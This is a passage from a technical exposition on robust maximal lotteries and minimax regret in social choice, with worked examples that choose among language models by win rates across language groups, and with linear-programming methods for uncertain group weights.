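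max_q max_i max(0, −1/2 p'M^(i)q) = −1/2 min_i min_q p'M^(i)q = −1/2 V(p)

We can drop the outer zero because setting q = p already makes the minimum zero or less. Minimizing the distance is therefore the same as maximizing V(p). The set used to compute this V(p) contains every weighted average of the k matrices, since averaging never lowers the minimum. In the EN and ES example, the lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) is 0.1 from the target, which corresponds to its guarantee of 40%.

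Bhatia and colleagues needed a distance because the chooser may be unable to reach the target. If the rival announces q first, the chooser can copy it and score one half in every group, but there may be no single p that does this against every q. Blackwell's solution was to repeat the game. He proved that if a player can reach a convex target whenever the rival announces first, the player's average payoff can approach that target over many rounds, even without knowing the rival's next choice.

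So a chooser who knows the group matrices and sees each past rival can bring the average win rate in every group as close to 50% as desired, or above it. The loss of 0.2 comes from committing once, in advance, to a lottery that must hold up against every rival. A company that revises its lottery every day may be able to avoid much of this loss, but a committee that makes only one decision cannot.

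### Three requirements

Khalaf and colleagues derive the robust value from three requirements on any score for a lottery and an ambiguity set:

- Agreement: if the set contains only one matrix, the score is the lottery's lowest expected margin under that matrix.
- Caution: if the chooser is unsure which of two sets is right, the score for the combined set is the lower of the two separate scores.
- Continuity: a slight change in the set changes the score only slightly.

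The combined set is the smallest convex set that contains both, so it includes the averages of their matrices. Two sets are close if every matrix in each set differs only slightly, in every entry, from some matrix in the other.

The proof starts with a set made of finitely many matrices and their averages. Agreement gives the score for each matrix by itself. Applying caution repeatedly, adding one matrix at a time, shows that the score for the whole set is the lowest of these scores. This completes the proof for any finite number of groups.

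If the set has a curved boundary, we can approximate it by picking finitely many of its matrices so that every matrix in the set is within ε of one of them. The smaller set, made up of these matrices and their averages, has a score equal to the lowest of the picked matrices' separate scores. Because of the bound on how much a lottery's value changes with the matrix, this score is within ε of the lowest score in the full set. As ε shrinks, the smaller set approaches the full set, so by continuity its score approaches the full set's score. The full set's score must therefore equal the lowest score in it, so only the robust value meets all three requirements.

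Continuity is unnecessary. Combining a set with a part of itself gives the same set, so caution already implies that a larger set never has a higher score. The score of a curved set therefore lies between the scores of two sets with flat sides, one just inside it and the other just outside. Agreement and caution determine both of those scores, which can be brought as close together as desired.

Agreement requires more than choosing a maximal lottery when the matrix is known. It also requires a loss of 0.2 to be equally bad under every matrix. Suppose one group prefers A to B by 0.2 and another prefers B to A by 0.6. A lottery that picks A with probability p_A loses 0.2(1 − p_A) to A in the first group and 0.6p_A to B in the second. These losses are equal at p_A = 1/4, so the robust lottery picks B three quarters of the time and loses at most 0.15 in either group. If each group's losses were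 instead divided by its largest margin, the score would still select a maximal lottery for each known matrix, but the robust lottery would pick A and B with equal probability. Using the full margins gives more influence to the group with the larger majority, which seems reasonable when margins represent numbers of people.

### How much pessimism is justified

Caution is the requirement that makes the score pessimistic. A chooser might instead give weight h to the worst case in the set and 1 − h to the best, a rule economists call α-maxmin. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this rule because it works from the ambiguity set without needing probabilities for its members. α-maxmin satisfies agreement and continuity for any h, but it satisfies caution only if h = 1.

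The robust lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) loses 0.2 to model 1 under EN, under ES and under every average of them, so its score is −0.2 for every h. The lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) loses 0.3 in its worst case, but in its best case, when the groups are equally large, it ties with every rival. Its score is therefore −0.3h, which is higher than −0.2 whenever h is below 2/3, so the robust lottery is the wrong choice for anyone who gives the best case more than a third of the weight.

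Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied how to choose when nothing is known about which possibility is more likely. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes their result that, under four axioms and some technical conditions, the choice depends only on each option's best and worst outcomes. One axiom is that listing the same possibility twice should make no difference. This rules out giving every listed group equal weight, since splitting one group into two identical halves would double its influence. But the axioms do not determine how much weight the worst outcome deserves relative to the best.

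Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave another argument for pessimism in 1989. They assumed that people like to hedge. If one ticket pays when most users are English speakers and another pays when most are Spanish speakers, someone who values the tickets equally should like a half share in each at least as much as either ticket alone. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) lists this axiom, called uncertainty aversion, beside more familiar ones such as continuity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply that the person judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over some set of probabilities. This is the case h = 1 in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020).

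This is a better reason for pessimism than assuming it, but it does not show that the chooser's set should include everything that could happen. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set represents the person's attitude to uncertainty, and a mildly cautious person has a small set. Khalaf and colleagues' chooser starts with a set and then guards against the worst matrix in it.

The EN and ES example shows what can go wrong if the set is too large. In both groups, 60% of people prefer model 1 to a draw from the robust lottery. Whatever the share of English speakers, some other lottery would tie with or beat every rival, while the robust lottery loses 0.2. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) proves that no alternative can beat a worst-case choice in expectation under every distribution considered possible. But a worst-case choice can still be best under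 none of them, as the robust lottery is here.

Choosing model 1 for certain loses nothing when English speakers make up at least half of users, and less than 0.2 when they make up more than a third. So the robust lottery gives a better guarantee than model 1 only if their share is below a third. A chooser who can rule out such low shares should leave them out of the set. The robust lottery is then (6/7, 1/7, 0), which loses at most about 0.09.

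The set should also reflect known group sizes, for the same reason. In the earlier example, one group prefers A by 0.2 and the other prefers B by 0.6. If the first group makes up 95% of the voters, the pooled margin favors A by 0.16. But if the set still includes both groups' matrices, the robust lottery picks B three quarters of the time, just as it would if the groups were equally large. If the sizes are certain and only the overall result matters, the set should contain only the pooled matrix, and the lottery should pick A.

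A chooser may still want the robust lottery for fairness, even when the group sizes are certain. Picking A leaves the small group with a win rate of 20% against B, while the robust lottery guarantees both groups at least 42.5%. The ambiguity set then represents people the chooser owes something to, and caution means giving priority to whichever group does worst, however small. Compared with picking A, the robust lottery lowers the guarantee for 95% of the voters by 7.5 percentage points to raise it for the other 5% by 22.5.

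## The case for minimising regret, and when it gives the same answer

The robust lottery has the smallest possible worst loss. The worst loss can be the wrong thing to minimize, because every choice may lose heavily under some matrices, and a heavy loss then does not mean the chooser made a mistake. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different criterion, now known as minimax regret. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result achievable in the same situation. Under minimax regret, the chooser picks the choice whose largest regret, over all situations the chooser considers possible, is smallest.

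Suppose a party must choose between two candidates, X and Y, to run against a mayor who will be hard to beat if the economy is strong.

| Candidate | Vote share, strong economy | Vote share, weak economy | Lowest share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 60% | 30% | 2 points |
| Y | 32% | 45% | 32% | 15 points |

If the party goes by the worst case, it picks Y, whose lowest share is two points higher than X's. But the party loses badly in a strong economy whoever runs, while in a weak economy only X wins. If the party minimises its maximum regret, it picks X, who is never more than two points behind the better candidate.

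Minimising regret has its own weakness, which is that adding a candidate the party does not nominate can change which of the others it does. Suppose a third candidate, Z, would get 50% in a strong economy and 20% in a weak one. The largest regrets are now 20 points for X, 18 for Y and 40 for Z, so the party switches from X to Y. Worst-case reasoning can't switch between X and Y in this way, since a candidate's lowest share does not depend on who else is available. A defender of regret can reply that Z's availability is relevant because the party could now have avoided the heavy defeat in a strong economy.

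### Choosing a winner from incomplete ballots

Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, were the first to apply minimax regret to voting. They gave a fuller account in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020). Voters seldom want to rank a long list of options, so the chooser may know only some of each voter's comparisons. A completion is any set of full rankings that agrees with what the voters have said. Each completion has a margin matrix, so a set of incomplete ballots also defines an ambiguity set.

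Earlier work asked which options are necessary winners, meaning that they win under every completion, and which are possible winners, meaning that they win under at least one. Neither idea settles what to choose, because there may be no necessary winner and many possible ones. Lu and Boutilier instead use the score s(a, v) that a voting rule gives to option a under completion v. For each pair of a choice a and a rival w, they compute the pairwise max regret, which is the furthest that a could fall behind w:

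PMR(a, w) = max_v [s(w, v) − s(a, v)]

The largest regret of a is its highest PMR against any rival, and the rule picks the option for which this number is lowest.

For Borda's rule the calculation is easy. With m options, a ballot gives m − 1 points to its first option, m − 2 to its second and so on down to zero. Total scores are sums over ballots, so an adversary who wants w to finish as far ahead of a as possible can complete each ballot separately. There are three cases:

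- If the voter is known to prefer a to w, the adversary keeps them close together. Option a leads by one point, plus one for every option known to lie between them.
- If the voter is known to prefer w to a, the adversary puts as many options between them as the known comparisons allow. Option w leads by one point, plus one for each of these.
- If the voter has not compared them, even indirectly, the adversary puts w above a and again fills the gap as far as possible.

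Suppose each member of the sports club has so far answered only one question. The 40 members in the first group said that they prefer the track (A) to the boathouse (B), the next 35 prefer the boathouse to the climbing wall (C), and the last 25 prefer the wall to the track. If the club chooses the track, the wall could finish this far ahead:

| Members | Known answer | Worst completion | Lead of C over A per ballot | Total |
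|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A over B | C, A, B | 1 | 40 |
| 35 | B over C | B, C, A | 1 | 35 |
| 25 | C over A | C, B, A | 2 | 50 |

The first two groups have not compared A with C. The adversary puts C above A but cannot put B between them, because the first group ranks B below A and the second ranks B above C. The third group prefers C to A, and B can go in the gap. PMR(A, C) is therefore 125 points. Against the boathouse, the 40 members who prefer A to B count as −1 each and the other 60 as 2 each, so PMR(A, B) is 80. The remaining pairs work the same way:

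| Choice | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 80 | 125 | 125 |
| B | 140 | | 95 | 140 |
| C | 125 | 135 | | 135 |

Minimax regret picks the track. Under the members' full rankings, the boathouse has 110 Borda points, the track 105 and the wall 85, so the club loses 5 points by choosing the track, far less than the worst-case loss of 125.

Computing time for Borda is proportional to the number of voters and to the cube of the number of options. Some other rules are much harder to compute. Under Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats, even checking whether an option has zero regret is intractable in general.

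Minimax regret for incomplete ballots differs from worst-case reasoning because the best achievable score varies between completions. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, give an example with five voters who each rank their top three of six candidates. Candidate a is certain to get 16 Borda points, and candidate b will get between 15 and 19. Worst-case reasoning picks a, whose minimum score is one point higher. Minimax regret picks b, because b can finish at most one point behind any other candidate, while a could finish three points behind b.

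The choice with the least regret may even be an option that cannot win. In another of Bentert and Skowron's examples, four voters all rank candidate a second, and each has a different favorite among the other four candidates. First place is worth three points, the next three places one point each, and last place nothing. Candidate a always gets four points, and the others share the remaining 20 of the 24 points, so at least one of them gets five or more. Yet a is never more than two points behind the winner, while each of the others could finish three behind. Lu and Boutilier, who found the first example of this kind, see nothing wrong with choosing such a compromise.

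The case for minimising regret assumes that differences in score measure how much better one result is than another. That is plausible for Borda points, but not every voting rule has a meaningful score. For a rule without one, we could give the winner a score of one and everybody else zero. Every option that is not certain to win would then have a largest regret of one, so the criterion would rank them all equally.

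### Deciding what to ask next

If the largest regret is too high, the chooser can ask the voters more questions. Lu and Boutilier's method starts with the option a that currently has the least regret and the rival w that could beat it by the most. Only answers that reduce w's possible lead over a can lower the regret of a, so the method picks the voter and question whose most helpful answer would reduce that lead the most. It then recalculates and repeats until the regret is zero or low enough to accept.

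In the club, a is the track and w is the wall. A member who has not compared the two counts as a one-point lead for the wall. If that member prefers the track, the track leads by at least one point instead, a change of at least two points. Each of the 25 members who already prefer the wall can change the margin by only one point, by revealing that they do not rank the boathouse between the wall and the track. So the next question, "Do you prefer the track to the wall?", should go to someone in the first two groups. If all 40 members of the first group answer yes, as their full rankings imply, the track's largest regret falls from 125 to 80. That regret is now relative to the boathouse, so the next question will compare the track with the boathouse.

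Lu and Boutilier tested the method with Borda's rule on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi and 3,662 rankings of the 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency at the 2002 Irish election. They simulated voters' answers by looking them up in the full rankings. For one type of question, a voter compared two options, and for the other, the voter named their next favorite. They compared their method with random questions and with a strategy designed to reveal as much as possible about the rankings, whether or not it matters for the winner. For next favorites, that strategy amounts to asking everyone for a first choice, then a second choice and so on. The table gives the average number of questions per voter until the regret reached zero, which proves that the choice is a Borda winner.

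| Data and question | Least-regret method | Learn the most | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, compare two | 11.82 | 20.64 | 20.63 |
| Sushi, next favorite | 3.40 | 4.18 | 5.50 |
| Dublin, compare two | 18.57 | 31.82 | 31.22 |
| Dublin, next favorite | 5.47 | 6.91 | 8.38 |

Finding the full rankings with an efficient sorting method would take about 25 comparisons per voter for sushi and 33 for Dublin. Proving who won took 47% as many for sushi and 56% for Dublin.

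An approximate answer took far fewer comparisons. In Dublin, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced the largest regret to 18% of its starting value, while the other two strategies needed about 24 and 26. But the starting value is 11 points per ballot, the gap between first and last place, so 18% of it is still a possible loss of about two points per ballot. The Dublin test also used only the 8% of ballots that ranked all 12 candidates, and those voters may not be typical. Because the method recalculates after each answer, it suits an online poll better than a polling station.

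The method needs fewer questions when voters have similar preferences. Lu and Boutilier also generated elections with 100 voters and 20 options from the Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around a central ranking. Each pair of options that a ranking orders differently from the central one multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. If φ is close to zero, nearly everyone agrees, and if φ is one, all rankings are equally likely. They simulated ten elections for each value of φ in 2011 and 100 in 2020. Both times, the method needed more questions as φ rose, and with almost random preferences it had to learn nearly the full rankings.

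Fixed lists of favorites provide much weaker guarantees. Bentert and Skowron study a rule closely related to the regret rule, but it compares scores by their ratio instead of their difference. If every voter names a top three out of ten candidates, their formula guarantees a choice with at least 35% of the Borda winner's score, and no other rule that uses such ballots can guarantee more. They found that asking each voter about a few random candidates usually works better, except when preferences have little or no structure. For Borda's rule, asking each voter about two candidates is enough to estimate the scores without bias. With 21 candidates and about 72,000 voters, the estimate of the winner's score would be within 1% of the true score with 99.9% probability. However, random questions give only a probable answer, while a regret of zero proves that the choice is optimal.

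### Why regret and the worst case coincide for lotteries

For lotteries that the chooser judges by expected margins, minimax regret and worst-case reasoning give the same answer. Write v(p, M) for the lowest expected margin of p against any rival under M, as before. The regret of p under M is the gap between the best achievable value and the value of p:

regret(p, M) = max_r v(r, M) − v(p, M)

The best achievable value is zero under every margin matrix, and a maximal lottery attains it. So

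regret(p, M) = 0 − v(p, M) = −min_q p'Mq

The largest regret over the ambiguity set is then

max_M regret(p, M) = −min_M min_q p'Mq = −V(p)

Minimizing the largest regret is therefore the same as maximizing the robust value V(p), so the lotteries that do so are exactly the robust lotteries. Khalaf and colleagues also write regret as −v when they bound the loss from estimating group weights from a sample.

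For EN and ES, the robust lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) has a largest regret of 0.2, and every other lottery has a larger one. The robust lottery also minimises the largest regret for the club's incomplete ballots. In some completions of those ballots, everybody prefers the wall to the track, so choosing the track for certain could lose by the full margin of 1. The robust lottery, about (0.37, 0.26, 0.37), loses at most 0.446 to any rival under any completion. With the same ballots, minimax regret picks the track when the chooser counts Borda points, and a fairly even lottery when the chooser counts expected margins against the worst rival.

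So someone who dislikes the pessimism of the robust lottery cannot escape it by switching to regret. On the other hand, the objection that a new option can change the benchmark does not apply, because the benchmark stays at zero however many options there are. (A new option can still change the robust lottery by serving as a new rival.)

The proof depends on measuring a lottery by its result against the worst rival. A chooser might instead learn which rival turned up and regret not having picked the best reply to it. Minimising that regret leads to a different rule, even if the matrix is known. Suppose option 1 beats options 2 and 3 by 0.1 each, while option 2 beats option 3 by 0.9. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner, so it has zero regret in the sense used above. But if the rival turns out to be option 3, choosing option 2 would have gained 0.8 more. To minimise the largest regret of this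 second kind, the chooser must pick option 2 with probability 8/9, although a majority prefers option 1. That makes sense for someone who expects weak rivals and wants to beat them by as much as possible, but it defeats the purpose of a maximal lottery.

### When some options are out of reach

The two criteria can select different lotteries when the best achievable value differs between matrices. This happens if the rival can use an option that the chooser cannot. The party in the first example could not nominate the mayor, and a company may have to compete with a language model it has no right to offer. A cost budget can have the same effect.

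Suppose the chooser cannot pick model 1, but it is still a possible rival, and the true matrix is either EN or ES. The chooser picks model 2 with probability x and model 3 otherwise. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3 by 0.6 each, so every available lottery loses to model 1 by 0.6 under EN. No available lottery loses by more than 0.6 to any rival under either matrix. Every available lottery therefore has a robust value of −0.6, so the chooser cannot use worst-case reasoning to decide between them.

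Under ES the lotteries do differ. The expected margin is 0.6(1 − 2x) against model 1 and −0.6(1 − x) against model 2, and it is never negative against model 3. The first falls as x rises and the second rises, so the best choice is where they meet, at x = 2/3, with a value of −0.2. The lottery (0, 2/3, 1/3) is therefore the best available under ES and as good as any other under EN. It is the only lottery with zero regret under both matrices. Always picking model 2, or always picking model 3, gives a regret of 0.4 under ES.

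Worst-case reasoning could give the same lottery if ties were broken by the best result under the other matrix. But if English speakers preferred model 1 to model 3 by 0.5 instead of 0.6, there would be no tie, and the two methods would give different lotteries.

| Lottery | Value under EN | Value under ES | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case: (0, 0.143, 0.857) | −0.514 | −0.514 | 0.314 |
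| Least regret: (0, 0.592, 0.408) | −0.559 | −0.245 | 0.045 |

Compared with the least-regret lottery, the worst-case choice raises the guaranteed win rate among English speakers from 22.0% to 24.3% but lowers it among Spanish speakers from 37.8% to 24.3%. If the chooser doesn't know which matrix is true and can do little to raise the win rate under the English one, minimax regret seems the better guide here. If the matrices stand for two groups who both have a claim on the chooser, the case is less clear, because English speakers are worse off under the least-regret lottery and may not care that little could have been done for them.

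Restricting the options also changes what belongs in the ambiguity set. Adding the averages of EN and ES to the set never changes a robust value, but it can change the largest regret. Go back to the original EN and ES, with model 1 unavailable, and let α be the share of English speakers. The expected margins against models 1 and 2 are

- against model 1: −0.6x + 0.6(1 − 2α)(1 − x)
- against model 2: −0.6(1 − x)

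They are equal when x = (2 − 2α)/(3 − 2α), and the best achievable value is then −0.6/(3 − 2α). The value of (0, 2/3, 1/3) is −0.2 − 0.4α, so its regret is

0.2 + 0.4α − 0.6/(3 − 2α)

This is zero at both ends and positive in between, peaking at about 0.107 where 3 − 2α = √3, or α ≈ 0.634.

| α | Best achievable value | Value of (0, 2/3, 1/3) | Regret of (0, 2/3, 1/3) | Regret of (0, 5/9, 4/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
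| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.3 | 0.06 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.634 | −0.346 | −0.454 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| 0.75 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

As α rises, the value of (0, 2/3, 1/3) falls linearly, while the best achievable value follows a curve above it. If every average is possible, the least-regret lottery is (0, 5/9, 4/9), whose regret never exceeds 1/15 (about 0.067). When all options are available, the best achievable value is zero for every α. A lottery's regret under an average of two matrices then cannot exceed the larger of its regrets under those two matrices, so adding averages to the set does not change any lottery's maximum regret.

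A chooser with restricted options therefore has to decide what the two matrices represent. If all the users will speak the same language but the chooser doesn't know which, the set should contain just EN and ES. If the audience may be mixed, the set should also contain their averages.

### Distortion

Distortion is another measure that compares a choice with the best one achievable, but it uses a ratio of costs. It treats voters and options as points in a space, where each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest and an option's cost is its average distance from the voters. The chooser knows the rankings but not the distances. The distortion of a lottery is the highest possible ratio of its expected cost to the cost of the best option, over all distances that fit the rankings. A two-voter example from *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) shows why lotteries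 help. One voter prefers a and the other prefers b. If the first is at a and the second is halfway between a and b, then b costs three times as much as a. But the second could instead be at b and the first halfway, and then a costs three times as much as b. Choosing either option outright therefore risks a ratio of 3, while tossing a coin limits it to 2.

In larger elections, 3 is still the best guarantee for rules that pick an option without a lottery. Shah's title gives the ratio he achieved with a lottery, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 2.1248 soon afterward in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Both papers relied on the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the mathematics. No lottery rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so there is little room for further improvement. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved in *Beating Metric Distortion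 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that even a lottery between two candidates can do better than 3, though their proof guarantees only a minuscule improvement.

Maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3, no better than a good rule that doesn't use chance. No rule that uses only pairwise counts, which are all the margin matrix records, can guarantee less than 3, even with a lottery. Cai and colleagues get a lower distortion by using more information. They change the game behind maximal lotteries so that one player draws two options from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and a random voter picks a favorite among the three. To find the best lottery for this game, the chooser needs to know how often each option is the favorite within each group of three. The resulting rule has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33, which is the lowest possible with that information.

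## How the value of the game is computed

When there are several possible margin matrices, both the lottery and the value of the game have to be computed. For the most common ambiguity sets, one linear program computes both. If there is only one matrix, the value is always zero, so the linear program only has to find the lottery.

### One inequality for each group and rival

Suppose the set contains the matrices M^(1) to M^(K) of K groups. Write e_a for the lottery that picks option a for certain, so that p'M^(k)e_a is the expected margin of p against a in group k. A robust lottery solves this program:

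- maximize t
- subject to p'M^(k)e_a ≥ t for every group k and every rival a,
- where the probabilities in p add up to one and none is below zero.

With m options there are mK inequalities of the first kind. At the solution, t equals the lowest of the mK expected margins, since otherwise it could be raised further. For EN and ES the inequalities are:

| Rival | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
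|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.6p_2 − 0.6p_3 ≥ t | −0.6p_2 + 0.6p_3 ≥ t |
| Model 2 | 0.6p_1 − 0.6p_3 ≥ t | 0.6p_1 − 0.6p_3 ≥ t |
| Model 3 | 0.6p_1 + 0.6p_2 ≥ t | −0.6p_1 + 0.6p_2 ≥ t |

The solution is the robust lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) with t = −0.2. As with a single matrix, the multipliers in the dual program are the adversary's probabilities, now for pairs of a group and a rival. They are 2/3 for English speakers with model 1 and 1/3 for Spanish speakers with model 3, the same mixture used earlier to prove that −0.2 is the best guarantee. Standard software returns the multipliers along with the solution, so the chooser also gets a proof that the lottery is optimal.

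The program needs no extra inequalities for the averages of the matrices, because each would be a weighted average of inequalities already in it.

### Uncertain group weights

This program protects against an electorate made up entirely of one group, however small the group is now. A chooser who roughly knows the group weights may want to allow only moderate shifts. Let w0 be the reference weights, such as the groups' shares of the votes so far. Khalaf and colleagues allow all weights w with

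1/2 Σ_k |w_k − w0_k| ≤ ρ

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between w and w0. It includes a factor of 1/2 because weight that moves from one group to another appears twice in the sum, once for the group it leaves and once for the group it joins. The radius ρ is therefore the largest share of weight that may move. If ρ = 0, only the pooled matrix is possible, and if ρ = 1, every average is possible.

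The permitted weights form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and for any lottery and rival, at least one corner is among the worst weights. We could therefore write one inequality for each corner and rival, but there may be far too many corners. With twenty equally large groups and ρ = 0.5, there are 1,847,560 corners, because the adversary can empty any ten groups and give their weight to any one of the other ten.

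Khalaf and colleagues use duality to avoid listing them. Fix a lottery p and a rival a, and let c_k = p'M^(k)e_a be the expected margin in group k. The adversary chooses the weights that make Σ_k w_k c_k as small as possible. To find a lower bound on the result, pick any baseline μ and an adjustment γ_k for each group such that μ + γ_k ≤ c_k. Let λ be at least as large as every adjustment, ignoring signs. Then for all permitted weights,

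Σ_k w_k c_k ≥ Σ_k w_k (μ + γ_k)

= μ + Σ_k w0_k γ_k + Σ_k (w_k − w0_k) γ_k

≥ μ + Σ_k w0_k γ_k − 2ρλ

The second line holds because the weights add up to one. The third line holds because the absolute changes in weight add up to at most 2ρ, and each change is multiplied by a number no larger than λ in absolute value. Every choice of μ, γ_k and λ gives a lower bound on the true minimum. Finding the highest of these bounds is the dual of the adversary's problem, so the highest bound equals the true minimum.

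This solves a difficulty with writing the chooser's problem as a linear program. The program cannot simply treat the weights as additional unknowns. It would then find the weights that suit the chooser best, and it would contain products of probabilities and weights, which are not linear. But t is at most the highest lower bound exactly when it is at most some lower bound, so the program can search for a good bound and a good lottery together:

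- maximize t
- subject to t ≤ μ_a − 2ρλ_a + Σ_k w0_k γ_{a,k} for every rival a,
- μ_a + γ_{a,k} ≤ p'M^(k)e_a for every rival a and group k,
- −λ_a ≤ γ_{a,k} ≤ λ_a for every rival a and group k,
- where p is a lottery.

An example with three groups shows what the new unknowns do. For each group, the table gives a lottery's expected margin against one rival and the adversary's worst weight for two values of ρ.

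| Group | Margin | Reference weight | Worst weight, ρ = 0.1 | Worst weight, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average margin | | 0 | −0.07 | −0.4 |

When ρ = 0.6, the best bound has a baseline of μ = −0.25, adjustments of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, and λ = 0.25. The baseline plus the adjustment is 0 for the first group, although its margin is 0.2. The adversary has taken all of that group's weight, so the extra 0.2 no longer helps the chooser. The value of the game falls at a rate of 2λ as the radius grows. Here that rate is 0.5, the difference between the margins of the second group, which is now losing weight, and the third, which is gaining it.

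The program has mK + 3m + 1 unknowns and, according to Khalaf and colleagues, O(mK) inequalities. Their LMArena data, with 23 models and four languages, requires 162 unknowns. Three options and the twenty equal groups above require 70 unknowns, while listing the corners would require about 5.5 million inequalities.

### A formula for small shifts

If ρ is small, the adversary's best move is to take ρ from the group where the lottery does best against the rival and give it to the group where it does worst. The expected margin then falls by ρ times the range, which is the difference between these two groups' margins. Writing R_a(p) for the range against rival a, we get

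V(p) = min_a [Σ_k w0_k p'M^(k)e_a − ρ R_a(p)]

So the robust value is the lowest, over all rivals, of the average margin minus ρ times the range of the margins. The dual bound confirms that no other shift lowers the average margin further. If μ is halfway between the highest and lowest margins, λ is half the range, and γ_k = c_k − μ, the bound equals the average margin minus ρ times the range.

The formula requires the group with the best margin to have a reference weight of at least ρ, so that it can lose that much. Khalaf and colleagues guarantee this by requiring ρ to be at most the smallest reference weight and at most one minus the largest. With two or more groups, the second requirement follows from the first, because the groups other than the largest together weigh at least as much as the smallest. The smallest language group in their LMArena sample is Chinese, with 6.9% of the votes,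 so the formula is exact for every lottery when ρ is at most 0.069.

For a larger ρ, the formula still gives a valid lower bound, but it can be too low. In the three-group example with ρ = 0.6, it gives −0.42 instead of −0.4, because it takes 0.6 of weight from a group that has only 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an exact formula for any radius, which amounts to moving the ρ of weight with the best margins to the worst group. In the example, the moved weight contributes 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 and the remaining 0.4 contributes −0.1, for a total of −0.4.

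Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same small-shift formula for expected costs, where the range term is added instead of subtracted. They interpret it as a trade-off between average performance and sensitivity to errors in the weights, and they show that the shape of the set determines how to measure sensitivity. If no group's weight may grow by more than 10% of its current value, the third group in the three-group example can grow only from 0.2 to 0.22, and the worst average margin is −0.02. This shift moves 0.05 of the weight in total. A total variation radius of 0.05 would allow all of that weight to go to the third group, and the worst average margin would be −0.035. Limiting growth by a percentage therefore protects a small, dissatisfied group less. For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which are common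 in language model training, the penalty for a small radius is proportional to the standard deviation across groups.

### How the lottery changes with the radius

Return to EN and ES, and suppose that English speakers make up 60% of users at present, so w0 = (0.6, 0.4). Let the chooser pick model 2 with probability x and model 1 otherwise. In both groups, the lottery loses to model 1 by 0.6x and never loses to model 2. Against model 3, its expected margin is 0.6 among English speakers and −0.6 + 1.2x among Spanish speakers. The average of these is 0.12 + 0.48x and the range is 1.2 − 1.2x, so the worst expected margin against model 3 is

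0.12 + 0.48x − ρ(1.2 − 1.2x)

The formula holds here for ρ up to 0.6, because English speakers have the better margin and their weight can fall by at most 0.6.

For ρ up to 0.1, this margin is nonnegative even if x = 0. English speakers remain at least half of the users, so model 1 ties with or beats every rival, and the robust lottery is (1, 0, 0) with a value of 0. For a larger ρ, always choosing model 1 would risk a loss to model 3. The chooser does best to raise x until the worst margins against models 1 and 3 are equal, which happens when

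x = (2ρ − 0.2)/(1.8 + 2ρ)

The robust game value is then −0.6x. At ρ = 0.6 every average of EN and ES is possible, and the lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0) again.

| ρ | Possible share of English speakers | Robust lottery | Guaranteed win rate | Same for (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50–70% | (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40–80% | (0.909, 0.091, 0) | 47.3% | 44% |
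| 0.3 | 30–90% | (0.833, 0.167, 0) | 45% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 20–100% | (0.769, 0.231, 0) | 43.1% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 0–100% | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | 40% | 20% |

So far we have considered only lotteries without model 3. At ρ = 0.2, where the robust lottery is exactly (10/11, 1/11, 0), the adversary can rule out lotteries that include it by using model 1 with 80% English speakers 6/11 of the time and model 3 with 40% English speakers the other 5/11.

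| Chooser's model | Rival 1, 80% English | Rival 3, 40% English | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.055 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.196 |

Models 1 and 2 both average −0.6/11, which is the value of the robust lottery, and model 3 does worse. The same argument works for every ρ between 0.1 and 0.6.

The maximal lottery for the pooled matrix jumps when the share of English speakers passes one half, but the robust lottery here changes gradually as the radius grows. If the reference weights turn out to be exactly right, the robust lottery at ρ = 0.2 has a win rate of only 47.3% against model 1, while choosing model 1 would have lost nothing. The chooser gives up 2.7 percentage points in that case to raise the guarantee by 3.3.

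### Separate intervals for each margin

If the uncertainty comes from having few votes, the chooser may know only an interval for each margin, L_ij ≤ M_ij ≤ U_ij. Against a given rival j, the expected margin of p is Σ_i p_i M_ij, which is lowest when every M_ij equals its lower bound L_ij. All of these entries can be at their lower bounds at once. The only link between entries is M_ij = −M_ji, and M_ji belongs to a different column of the matrix, which matters only when the rival is i. Therefore

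V(p) = min_j Σ_i p_i L_ij

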